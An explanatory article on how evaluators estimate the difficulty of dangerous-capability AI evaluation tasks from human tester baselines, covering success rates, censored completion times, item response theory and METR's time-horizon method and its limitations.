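# Estimating the difficulty of dangerous-capability evaluation tasks from human tester performance

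## What task difficulty means and why human testers are used to measure it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. To interpret the count, they need to know how hard the tasks are. One way to find out is to have people attempt the same tasks and record who succeeds and how long they take.

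If a model solves 6 of 10 hacking tasks, what that score shows about its ability depends on how hard the tasks are for people. If second-year computing students solve all ten in an afternoon, the model is less capable at these tasks than the students. If professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owners' consent, need several days for each of the same six and fail the other four, the model can do work that few people can do. Human testers also help explain the model's four failures, which may mark the limit of its ability or may come from faults that make the tasks impossible for anybody. If even one person solves a task, it doesn't have such a fault.

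Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises in which the solver exploits a weakness to recover a hidden string, called the flag. The format suits measurement because the solver either recovers the flag or does not. A human tester is a person who attempts an evaluation task so that evaluators can measure its difficulty, and a baseline is one such attempt, recorded with its outcome and duration. The reference population is the group whose performance defines the task's difficulty, such as novices or working professionals. Describing something as "a two-hour task" means little unless the reference population is specified.

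Just as a human tester gets a set number of hours, a model gets a token budget, which caps how much text it may process and produce in one attempt. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so any comparison with people depends on both the time limit and the token budget.

Some writers call human testers baseliners, participants or red-teamers. "Red-teamer" is ambiguous because in AI safety it more often means someone who attacks the model itself, for example by writing prompts meant to get past its refusals. That work tests the model's safeguards but doesn't measure how hard a hacking task is, since the red-teamer never attempts the task. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) made a similar distinction in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. They recruited students to attack a university computer system in order to produce measurements, and contrasted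 them with the "tiger teams" that companies send to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems.

### Three meanings of difficulty

"Hard" can mean that few people succeed, that success takes a long time, or that it takes a lot of skill. The three often go together, but they don't have to.

In a hypothetical example, 20 security professionals each attempt two CTF tasks, with a limit of eight hours per task. The first task hides the flag behind a flawed encryption scheme. Two testers recognise the flaw from earlier work and finish in ten minutes, while the other 18 run out of time. The second task requires searching a huge pile of server logs for traces of a password, and 18 testers finish it in about six hours each. The encryption task is much harder if difficulty is measured by success rate (10% against 90%), but the log task is about 36 times harder if it is measured by how long successful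 testers took. The encryption task also requires a specialist, while the log task mainly requires patience.

Which of these matters depends on the threat. Skill and the share of people who succeed are the relevant measures if the worry is that a model will give new abilities to an unskilled attacker. If the worry is that many copies of a model will cheaply do work that now takes professionals weeks, the relevant measure is time. In biology, accuracy often matters more than speed because a single wrong step can ruin an experiment.

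Skill is the hardest of the three to observe because evaluators have to infer it by comparing groups of testers, whereas they can read success rates and completion times directly from the baselines. If 20 cryptographers attempted the same encryption task, perhaps 18 would solve it. That would raise the success rate from 10% to 90%, though those who succeeded might still take about ten minutes.

Researchers who model attacks routinely keep these quantities separate. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) uses attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps, and treats an attack's minimum time, cost and skill as separate metrics. In its running example, bank robbers break in (1.00 units of time), open the safe, and escape (0.20). To open the safe, they can find the key (0.50) while they obtain the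 combination (1.00), so the robbery takes 2.20 in total. If they had to do those two jobs one after the other, it would take 2.70, but no step would require more skill. Long evaluation tasks can be hard in the same way, because many steps have to be done in sequence.

### Origins in educational testing and security research

The share of people who succeed is the older measure, and it comes from education, where test designers have long expressed the difficulty of an exam question as the proportion of examinees who answer it correctly. As in the cryptographers example, this proportion depends on who took the exam. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate task difficulty and solver ability together from records of success and failure, was developed largely to address this problem. In its basic form, it ignores how long people took.

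In reliability engineering, a standard measure of a machine is its mean time to failure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed adapting this approach to security by treating a breach as the counterpart of a failure. But a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however poorly it would resist an attack. They thought even the time an attacker spends working would rarely be a sufficient measure. A bribe, for example, takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. They therefore replaced time with effort, which was meant to include money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and suggested measures such as the mean effort to the next breach.

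Nobody had a formula for effort, though. Olovsson and Jonsson tried to collect the data needed to derive one in a pilot experiment, which Littlewood and Brocklehurst joined. They believed it was the first experiment of its kind. To avoid the question of skill, they chose similar attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with a spare-time interest in computers. The target was a set of 22 workstations in ordinary use. Over seven weeks the attackers filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports.

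The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Nine students tried the most popular attack, which was to restart a workstation in a mode that gives whoever sits at it full control of the machine, and all nine succeeded. That is a success rate of 100% among those who tried, 69% among the 13 who took an active part, and 41% among the 22 who came to the first briefing. Some students reported as one attack what others split into two, and the researchers warned against reading much into the totals. Time was also hard to interpret. One run of a password-guessing program took about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and revealed seven passwords, but the machines did nearly all of that work.

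Later experiments at the same university used other reference populations. The attackers in *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1995) were undergraduates with little security expertise and almost no knowledge of the system. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity.

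The best-known result of this work comes from *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997). From the experimental data, Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that an attacker passes through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expected breaches to be rare in the first and last phases, for different reasons, and considerably more likely in the standard phase. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means that an attacker's chance of a breach in the next hour didn't depend on how long ago the last one had happened. Reliability engineers assume the same pattern for many machine failures, so their methods might apply to breaches too.

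The result is encouraging for estimating task difficulty because it suggests that attackers' times are regular enough to model. But the times were regular in only one phase, and they came from repeated breaches of one system, whereas an evaluator wants to know about one task that many people attempt. The learning phase also suggests caution about short attempts, because a tester who gives up after an hour may have spent that hour learning how the system works.

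*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory; preprint 2005, published 2006) presents a model for estimating how long attackers need to compromise industrial control systems. It defines time-to-compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a component of a system. The model takes the attacker's skill into account, using four levels from novice to expert.

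In McQueen and colleagues' model, an attacker who already has a working exploit, meaning a program that takes advantage of a known vulnerability, needs eight hours on average, whether novice or expert. Skill changes the chance of having such an exploit. The model assumes 9,447 known vulnerabilities, with 50 ready exploits available to a novice and 450 to an expert. For a component with ten known vulnerabilities, this gives the novice about a 5% chance of having a working exploit and the expert about 38%. Attackers without one must find or write one, and the researchers judged that a novice could use 15% of vulnerabilities and an expert all of them. If none of the known vulnerabilities is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new one, which by their formula takes a novice about 193 days and an expert about 21.

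The model puts numbers on the pattern seen in the encryption task, which is quick for anyone who has the key piece and very slow or hopeless for everyone else. It illustrates the pattern well but is weak evidence for it. The eight-hour figure rests partly on Jonsson's finding that teams of two non-professionals needed about four hours on average. McQueen and colleagues doubled that "somewhat arbitrarily" to count both people's time. The 15% figure comes from one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities, of which he thought a novice could use three. McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that some of their assumptions had not been validated.

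### Entry into AI evaluation in 2024

AI evaluators faced the same problem once models could attempt long computer tasks on their own. In Google DeepMind's 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations, Mary Phuong and colleagues tested models on persuasion, deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. When a model could not finish a task, they divided the task into milestones. When the model made no progress on a milestone, a human expert went down a ranked list of its proposed next actions and picked the first that looked useful. The researchers measured this help in bits of information, counting more bits the further down the list the expert had to go.

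That procedure measures how far a particular model is from success, which is little help in judging how hard the task would be for a person. It also counts one bit for even the top action on the list, so a string of trivial steps can add up to the same total as one obscure step.

In an example protocol from March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorted tasks into seven levels of difficulty by how long they take a human. The protocol concerns models that could do harm without a person guiding them. The lowest level contains quick questions and coding tasks that take one to four minutes. Replicating a machine-learning paper falls in the 4 to 16 hour level. In the top level, at 64 to 256 hours, the model has to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of machines under the attacker's control. The top two levels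 contained only one or two tasks.

METR chose time partly for practical reasons. Time is relatively objective to measure, and it can be converted into a cost, so a person and a model can be compared directly. The protocol sets the model's token budget at no less than twice the cost of the human labour. If a task takes a person eight hours at 100 dollars an hour, the model's budget is at least 1,600 dollars. METR granted that a model that succeeded at a much higher cost could still be a concern, but it saw little benefit from larger budgets for the models of early 2024.

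The other reasons were conjectures about models. If a model fails mainly because it makes occasional slips, it will fail longer tasks more often. And if its training depends on feedback from completed tasks, that training will include few long tasks because checking them takes a lot of resources. Either would make human time a fair guide to how hard a task is for a model. Neither had been established, and METR itself wrote that the hours a task takes a human are "not a great metric" of difficulty for models, or of the capabilities that create risk.

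A scale based on successful completion times can underrate the difficulty of a task that few people can do. The encryption task would fall in the band of 4 to 15 minutes, alongside small debugging problems, because its two successful attempts each took ten minutes, even though nine in ten professionals cannot do it. METR acknowledged that a model might be very dangerous because of a narrow talent and still score low on its task suite. It prioritized broad computer tasks because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be generalists.

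Evaluators now use several kinds of evidence about difficulty, which relate to different meanings of the word. They time skilled people attempting a task and use the results to assign it a time rating, the single human completion time that represents the task. Competition records cover far more people and show both the share of teams that solved a task and the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. Where nobody has attempted a task, experts can estimate how long it would take. Trials, common in biology, compare people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. The improvement with access is called uplift, and the group without access also shows how many people fail unaided. The models' own results are evidence as well, because they show whether the tasks that people find hard are the ones that models fail.

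## How success rates and times become a difficulty estimate

An evaluator has to turn the outcomes and durations from baselines into a measure of difficulty. Suppose that eight security professionals each have eight hours to attempt a CTF task. Five recover the flag, after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 hours, and the other three are still working when the time runs out. Depending on the method, the estimated time for a typical professional ranges from about 2.5 to 5.4 hours. Most of the difference comes from how each method treats the three people who did not finish.

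### Success rates

The simplest summary of the eight attempts is the success rate, which is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Comparing it with results from other tasks and other testers requires a scale that covers both. The most basic form of item response theory, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, provides one:

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A tester whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. A success rate of 62.5% means odds of 5 to 3, and the natural logarithm of those odds, 0.51, is the gap between ability and difficulty. If the eight professionals are equally able, the task's difficulty is therefore about half a unit below their ability.

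The scale has no natural zero. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) points out, for a closely related formula, that only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. A difficulty of 0.6 therefore means little until someone ties the scale to known people or tasks.

Testers usually differ in ability, and ignoring this can reverse a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Suppose ten experts with an ability of 2 attempt one task and eight succeed, while ten students with an ability of −1 attempt another and two succeed. The students' task is slightly easier, despite its much lower success rate. The experts' 80% success rate puts their task 1.39 units below their ability, at a difficulty of 0.61, and the students' 20% success rate puts theirs 1.39 units above their ability, at 0.39. Evaluators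 can estimate abilities only from results on several tasks, and they can put experts and students on one scale only if both groups have attempted some of the same tasks.

Differences in ability within a group also distort the estimate. If half the testers have an ability of 3 and half an ability of −3, most of the stronger half and almost none of the weaker half will succeed at a task with a difficulty of 1, for an overall success rate of about 45%. An evaluator who assumed that everyone had the average ability of 0 would estimate the difficulty as 0.2 instead of 1.

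Small samples are a bigger problem in practice because skilled testers are expensive. If five testers attempt a task and all fail, the result rules out only success rates above about 45%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. This is because the chance of five failures in a row is (1 − p)^5, where p is the true success rate, and that chance is still 5% when p is 45%. Twenty failures in a row lower the bound to 14%, and 59 lower it to just under 5%.

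For the eight professionals, an exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 24% to 91%. On the ability scale, that puts the difficulty between 1.1 units above the testers' ability and 2.4 units below it. When everyone fails, the formula has no best estimate, since a higher difficulty always fits the failures a little better. Liu and colleagues, who estimate difficulty from the results of AI models, left out the tasks that no model had solved in one set of hacking challenges because their difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

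A success rate also depends on the time limit. With a two-hour limit, three of the same eight professionals would have succeeded. In 1937, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to remove this dependence by defining a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success given infinite time (recounted in van der Linden, 2009, *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*). Evaluators can't give testers infinite time, so they need to model time as well.

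### Completion times

Completion times for the same task tend to differ by multiples. They can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few slow attempts skew the distribution to the right. Taking logarithms removes much of this skew because it turns equal ratios into equal distances. On a log scale, 1 hour is as far from 2 hours as 4 hours is from 8.

Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean. For the five successes, it is the fifth root of 96 (1 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 6), or about 2.5 hours, compared with an ordinary mean of 3 hours. The difference is much larger when one person is very slow. If there had been no time limit and the slowest successful tester had taken 60 hours instead of 6, the ordinary mean would have risen to 13.8 hours and the geometric mean only to 3.9.

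If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the times are lognormal and their geometric mean estimates the median. Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, checked this using response times from a computerised test used by the US armed forces. The lognormal distribution fitted them very well, while a normal distribution missed their skew. Exam questions take far less time than most hacking tasks, but there is some evidence for longer tasks too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in the METR study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report that their skilled testers' times were roughly lognormal and that the geometric mean predicted AI models' results better than the ordinary mean did.

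In van der Linden's statistical model, each person has a speed and each task has a time intensity, meaning the amount of work it requires:

log(time) = time intensity − speed + random variation

With natural logarithms, a task with a time intensity of 1.39 typically takes a person of speed 0 four hours, since e^1.39 is about 4. A person with a speed of 0.69 is twice as fast and typically takes two hours. The amount of random variation can differ between tasks. As with ability and difficulty, evaluators can separate speed from time intensity only if the same people attempt several tasks. If testers each make one attempt at a single task, a fast time could come from a fast tester or from luck.

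Time intensity is separate from difficulty. Van der Linden's example is a pair of sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The longer sum takes more time, but anyone who can add the three-digit numbers will have little trouble with the rest. His framework uses one formula for whether the answer is correct and another for how long it took, and estimates the correlation between difficulty and time intensity from the data. In the applications he reviews, the correlation ranged from 0.65 on a military arithmetic test to −0.33 on the quantitative section of a business school admissions test, where harder questions tended to take less time. It was positive in most of them, but an evaluator can't assume that the time a task takes reflects its difficulty.

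The framework also assumes that people work at a steady speed. This is plausible for an exam (van der Linden and colleagues found only a negligible warm-up effect in an accountancy exam), but less so for an eight-hour attempt to break into an unfamiliar system.

A more important difference from exams is that a person who doesn't find the flag has no completion time, whereas a person who answers an exam question wrongly still finishes it, so their time is recorded.

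### Attempts that ran out of time

The three unfinished attempts are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that each of those testers would have needed more than eight hours. Leaving them out gives the 2.5-hour figure, the typical time of people who succeed within eight hours. Counting each as eight hours gives a geometric mean of 3.9 hours, which is still too low because none of the three had finished by then.

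Survival analysis, developed to study how long people live or how long machines run, was designed for this kind of record. Its simplest tool is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which tracks the share of testers who have not yet finished. At each success, the curve falls in proportion to the number of people still working:

- At 1 hour, one of eight testers finishes, and the unfinished share falls to 87.5%.
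- At 2 hours, two of the remaining seven finish, and it falls to 62.5%.
- At 4 hours, one of five finishes, and it falls to 50%.
- At 6 hours, one of four finishes, and it falls to 37.5%, where it stays until the limit.

The median is the time at which the curve first reaches 50%, which is 4 hours. The curve stays at exactly 50% until the next success at 6 hours, so some software reports the midpoint, 5 hours. Both conventions are reasonable, but with eight testers the choice between them changes the estimate by an hour.

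The area under the same curve measures the average time spent on the task within the limit. For the eight professionals, it is 4.9 hours, a figure that doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened after eight hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies this approach to AI models. It tracks how many steps a model takes before it ends an episode, treats models that reach the 20-step limit as censored, and reports the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve as an average number of steps.

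A censored lognormal fit makes such a guess by finding the median and spread that make the whole record most probable. Each success contributes the probability of finishing at about that time, and each unfinished attempt contributes the probability of needing more than eight hours. The best fit has a median of 5.1 hours and a spread of about a factor of three, so roughly two thirds of such professionals would take between 1.7 and 15 hours. By the same fit, half of the people still working at eight hours would finish by about 14.5 hours.

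A constant-rate, or exponential, fit is easier to calculate. In this fit, the hourly chance of success never changes, which is the pattern Jonsson and Olovsson found in the times between breaches. The eight testers worked for 15 + 24 = 39 hours and produced five successes, a rate of 0.128 per hour, or an average of 7.8 hours per success. The median time to success is 7.8 × ln 2, or 5.4 hours.

| Method | Estimate | Treatment of the three unfinished attempts |
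|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.5 hours | Leaves them out |
| Geometric mean with 8 hours filled in | 3.9 hours | Counts them as successes at 8 hours |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 4 hours | Uses only the fact that they needed more than 8 hours |
| Censored lognormal median | 5.1 hours | Places them in the upper part of a bell curve fitted to everyone's log times |
| Constant-rate median | 5.4 hours | Gives them the same hourly chance of finishing as before |

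The last three estimates are closer than they look. At four hours, half the testers had finished, while both fitted curves give a share of about 40%, so both reach 50% later. The two curves fit the eight results almost equally well, and eight attempts are far too few to choose between them. The 2.5-hour figure describes only people who finish in time, so more data of the same sort would not bring it closer to the others.

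All three survival methods assume that testers who stop before finishing have the same prospects as those still working at that point. This holds when a time limit stops everyone at eight hours, but it often fails when testers give up, because those who quit tend to be stuck. Suppose the three unsuccessful testers had quit after three hours each. The total working time would fall to 24 hours, and the constant-rate median would drop from 5.4 hours to 3.3. The Kaplan-Meier curve would fall to zero at six hours, as if everyone would have finished by then. The task would look easier only because the testers who failed had stopped sooner. Evaluators can limit this problem by paying testers to use the full time and by recording why each attempt ended.

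The three testers who ran out of time might never finish, because they might lack a piece of knowledge that the task requires. If so, the predictions about when they would finish are wrong, and a success rate of 62.5% and a typical time of 2.5 hours among those who succeed describe the task better. The encryption task from the previous section is an extreme case. The geometric mean of its two successful times is ten minutes, but the constant-rate median is about 50 hours because 18 of the 20 testers ran out of time after eight hours. The Kaplan-Meier curve never falls below 90%, so it has no median. No single time describes this task, so an evaluator would do better to report the success rate beside the times.

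Differences in skill also make it hard to check whether testers succeed at a constant rate. If four experts each have a constant rate of 1 success per hour and four novices each have a constant 0.1, the average rate at the start is 0.55. After three hours nearly all the experts have finished, and the average among those still working is about 0.16. The group seems to slow down even though nobody's rate has changed.

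*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies this old point from demography to the failures of AI models and people on tasks of different lengths. Gus Hamilton had fitted such data with a curve whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and lower when the rate falls during a task. He found values of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. According to the paper, whether the rate falls during a task or only appears to fall because the tasks differ can't be determined from success rates across a set of tasks. Separating the two requires repeated attempts at the same task, and a person can't attempt a task afresh once they have solved it.

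### From time ratings to a time horizon

Once each task has a time rating, evaluators can summarise an AI model's results as a time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In the formula, p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's time rating and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), or 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find h and β, the researchers run the model several times on each task and choose the values that make its record of successes and failures most probable. They give less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

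With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the tasks in the original study, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If a model has this slope and a 2-hour horizon, an 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or 23%.

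| Time rating of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same formula gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Setting 0.6 × (log h − log t) equal to 1.386 gives a difference of 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, in line with this factor of about five.

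The base of the logarithm matters when combining numbers from different documents. METR (2026), in a review of its modelling assumptions, writes the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is correct for natural logarithms. A base-2 slope of 0.6 corresponds to 0.87 in natural logarithms, which gives 24 minutes again. Using 0.6 in this expression would wrongly give 12 minutes.

A time horizon of 2 hours refers to an amount of human labour, and the model may do the same work in a few minutes. METR (2026), in a separate note on the limitations of time horizons, makes this distinction and lists as a misinterpretation the idea that the model can work alone for 2 hours. The horizon is also not the length of the longest task the model has completed, since the model in the example would still succeed on about one in seven 16-hour tasks.

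Errors in the time ratings cause errors in the horizon. If every rating were half as long as it should be, the horizon would be half as long too. For the eight-tester task, a model with a 2-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 45% if the task is rated at 2.5 hours, and 31% if it is rated at 5.1 hours.

Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean of the successful baseline times, as in the 2.5-hour figure. They left out failures because collecting enough attempts to model them on every task would have been impractical, and because many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. The second reason is fair if the aim is to measure how long competent work takes. But the researchers acknowledge that leaving out failures makes the ratings too short, especially for long tasks, which people often fail, and so makes AI models look less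 capable than they are. METR's later review lists unsuccessful baselines among the things its statistical model still does not account for.

METR estimates that 80% of individual successful baselines fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If these errors are random and independent, averaging five successes narrows the factor to about 1.6. Where a suite contains many tasks with only one or two successes, the longest ratings are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long as well. METR's rough correction would shorten these horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

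The estimate of random error is also limited because it comes only from successes. Among the five successful professionals in the example, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their times is 0.69, close to METR's figure of 0.78. The censored fit to all eight gives 1.10. On tasks that many people fail, the times people need probably vary more than the times in successful baselines. Random error and the omission of failures shift the horizon in opposite directions, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

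The shape of the curve also matters, especially for models near the upper end of the test suite. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to perfect success on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The fitted curve became steeper and, with few long tasks to constrain its other end, crossed 50% earlier. Other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about two.

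### How this differs from item response theory

METR's formula looks like the one-parameter model at the start of this section, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. However, item response theory estimates difficulty from successes and failures, whereas METR fixes it in advance from human times and estimates only each AI model's ability and slope.

Kwa and colleagues compare their formula with the two-parameter version of item response theory, in which each task has its own slope, called its discrimination. The slope is steep if the task sharply separates strong solvers from weak ones, and shallow if success depends mostly on luck. Their formula has one slope for each AI model, which needs fewer parameters because there are many more tasks than models. It also gives the result directly in hours, and each model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models the researchers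 tested. Item response theory produces scores without units, so Liu and colleagues convert theirs into hours using tasks that people have timed.

The drawback of METR's formula is that outcomes can't correct a misleading time rating. If every capable AI model failed the encryption task, item response theory would raise the task's estimated difficulty despite its ten-minute rating. Under METR's formula, the failures would instead count as evidence that the models are unreliable on short tasks.

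The formula also gives every task of the same length the same predicted success rate. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* objects that such tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower a horizon more than the easy ones raise it. On this view, METR's horizons apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length, and would be shorter if they allowed for the variation.

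METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose roughly as the formula assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

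## Timed attempts by skilled professionals

The time ratings behind METR's horizons come mostly from professionals whom METR paid to attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and they ranged from one minute to 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench). The other 66 were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. METR wrote these so that it could also measure old models, which fail all the longer tasks.

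### How METR ran the baselines

The HCAST testers worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI models. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating, and discarded attempts in which testers had used AI tools against the rules. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

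METR's advertisement for testers, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Nathan Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* quotes a wider range from METR's description of HCAST, with pay of $50 to $100 an hour plus $25 to $150 in bonuses. Successful testers earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time that all testers spent on the task. The fastest tester earned a further bonus of the full rate times that average. METR paid for up to eight hours per task.

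A program scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR set a target score that testers tried to reach, and it used the same target for the models. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR also confirmed that every task could be completed by at least one person, but many of those trial runs were by its own staff or under looser conditions, so it left them out of the baselines.

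The single-step tasks needed a different procedure because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. METR employees did them in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. Each task got three or four attempts, and METR dropped five of the original 71 tasks because more than one person failed them.

In total, Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours:

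| Tasks | Baselines | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 558 | 286 | 51% |
| Single steps | 249 | 236 | 95% |

The single steps take seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the 558 longer attempts, which averaged about four and a half hours each. Of the 169 tasks the researchers counted, 148 had baselines. They estimated the time ratings for the other 21, all from HCAST.

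In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues attribute the 286 successes to about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would make the success rate 62% rather than 51%. The other hundred or so attempts included in the 51% figure may be from RE-Bench, where testers had no target to reach. At either rate, a large share of paid, experienced testers didn't finish the task they started.

### Why so many attempts failed

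Like boredom and the wrong expertise, quitting early caused some failures that had little to do with a task's difficulty. In the attempts that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people sometimes abandoned tasks that seemed well within their ability. METR had encouraged testers to drop tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. The pay scheme also rewarded guessing quickly or quitting early, since a stuck tester could expect to earn more on another task.

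David Rein, who co-wrote the study, discussed why some testers failed in an interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). METR matched testers to tasks by hand, so someone with the right background on paper might never have used the one tool that a task required. Technical faults in the test setup also caused some failures. Rein argued that a success is much more informative than a failure, because it proves that someone can do the task in that time, while a failure has many possible causes.

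Even so, rating tasks by successful attempts alone makes long tasks, on which often fewer than half the testers succeeded, look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people from 1 to 10 hours, with every duration equally likely, and the other from 1 to 100 hours. If testers stop at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both get a rating of about 4 hours, the geometric mean of those times. Without the cut-off, the geometric means would be about 4.8 and 39 hours. The success rates, 78% and 7%, would distinguish the tasks, but the rating doesn't use them.

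Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the testers, using the same method as for the models. They expected about eight hours, since METR paid for up to that long, but the result was about 1.5 hours, meaning that testers had an even chance of success on tasks rated at that length. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the same study, had already outperformed the people who set the ratings. The researchers considered the human figure artificially low because of the incentive to quit.

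The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%. It proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the testers. This would avoid comparing all of a model's attempts with only the successful human ones. But part of the human failure rate reflects METR's pay scheme, so a different scheme would change the standard even if the models and tasks stayed the same. For a cyberattack task, an evaluator would want to know the results under both standards and how many of the unsuccessful testers had actually used their eight hours.

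### Fixing the time and measuring the score

RE-Bench avoids some of these problems by fixing the time and measuring the score. Its tasks have no natural finish. In one, the tester has to restore as much performance as possible to a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) are in scrambled order. In another, the tester makes a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. METR told testers to get the best score they could in eight hours. Nobody has to reach a target, so a partial solution still gets a score, and there is no completion time to censor.

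To use these tasks in calculating a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues had to convert the scores into passes and failures. They rated every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and set its pass mark at the mean score of testers who had worked for seven to nine hours. If four such testers scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.3, the pass mark would be 0.6 and only one would pass. A single very high score can raise the mark well above what a typical tester achieves. Testers also had access to AI tools, which may have raised the mark further.

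As a result, an eight-hour rating has two meanings in the same dataset. For an HCAST task, it means that the people who reached the target typically needed eight hours. For a RE-Bench task, it means that people who worked for eight hours averaged the passing score, and perhaps half of them fell short of it. The RE-Bench standard is more demanding in one respect, because a model has to match an average professional's best effort rather than just produce something that works. o3 passed in 40% of its RE-Bench attempts, o4-mini in 27% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%.

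Kwa and colleagues also tried dropping the pass marks and using models' scores directly on all tasks. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They thought the method overstated what recent models can do, because averaging 0.5 on most tasks is easier than matching people half the time.

### Contractors and maintainers

Rein told Filan that timing random people would be uninformative because they don't do this kind of work. METR wanted testers who might do the tasks in their jobs. But professionals with similar skills can differ greatly in how well they know a particular system, and METR used its own software to measure how much this familiarity matters.

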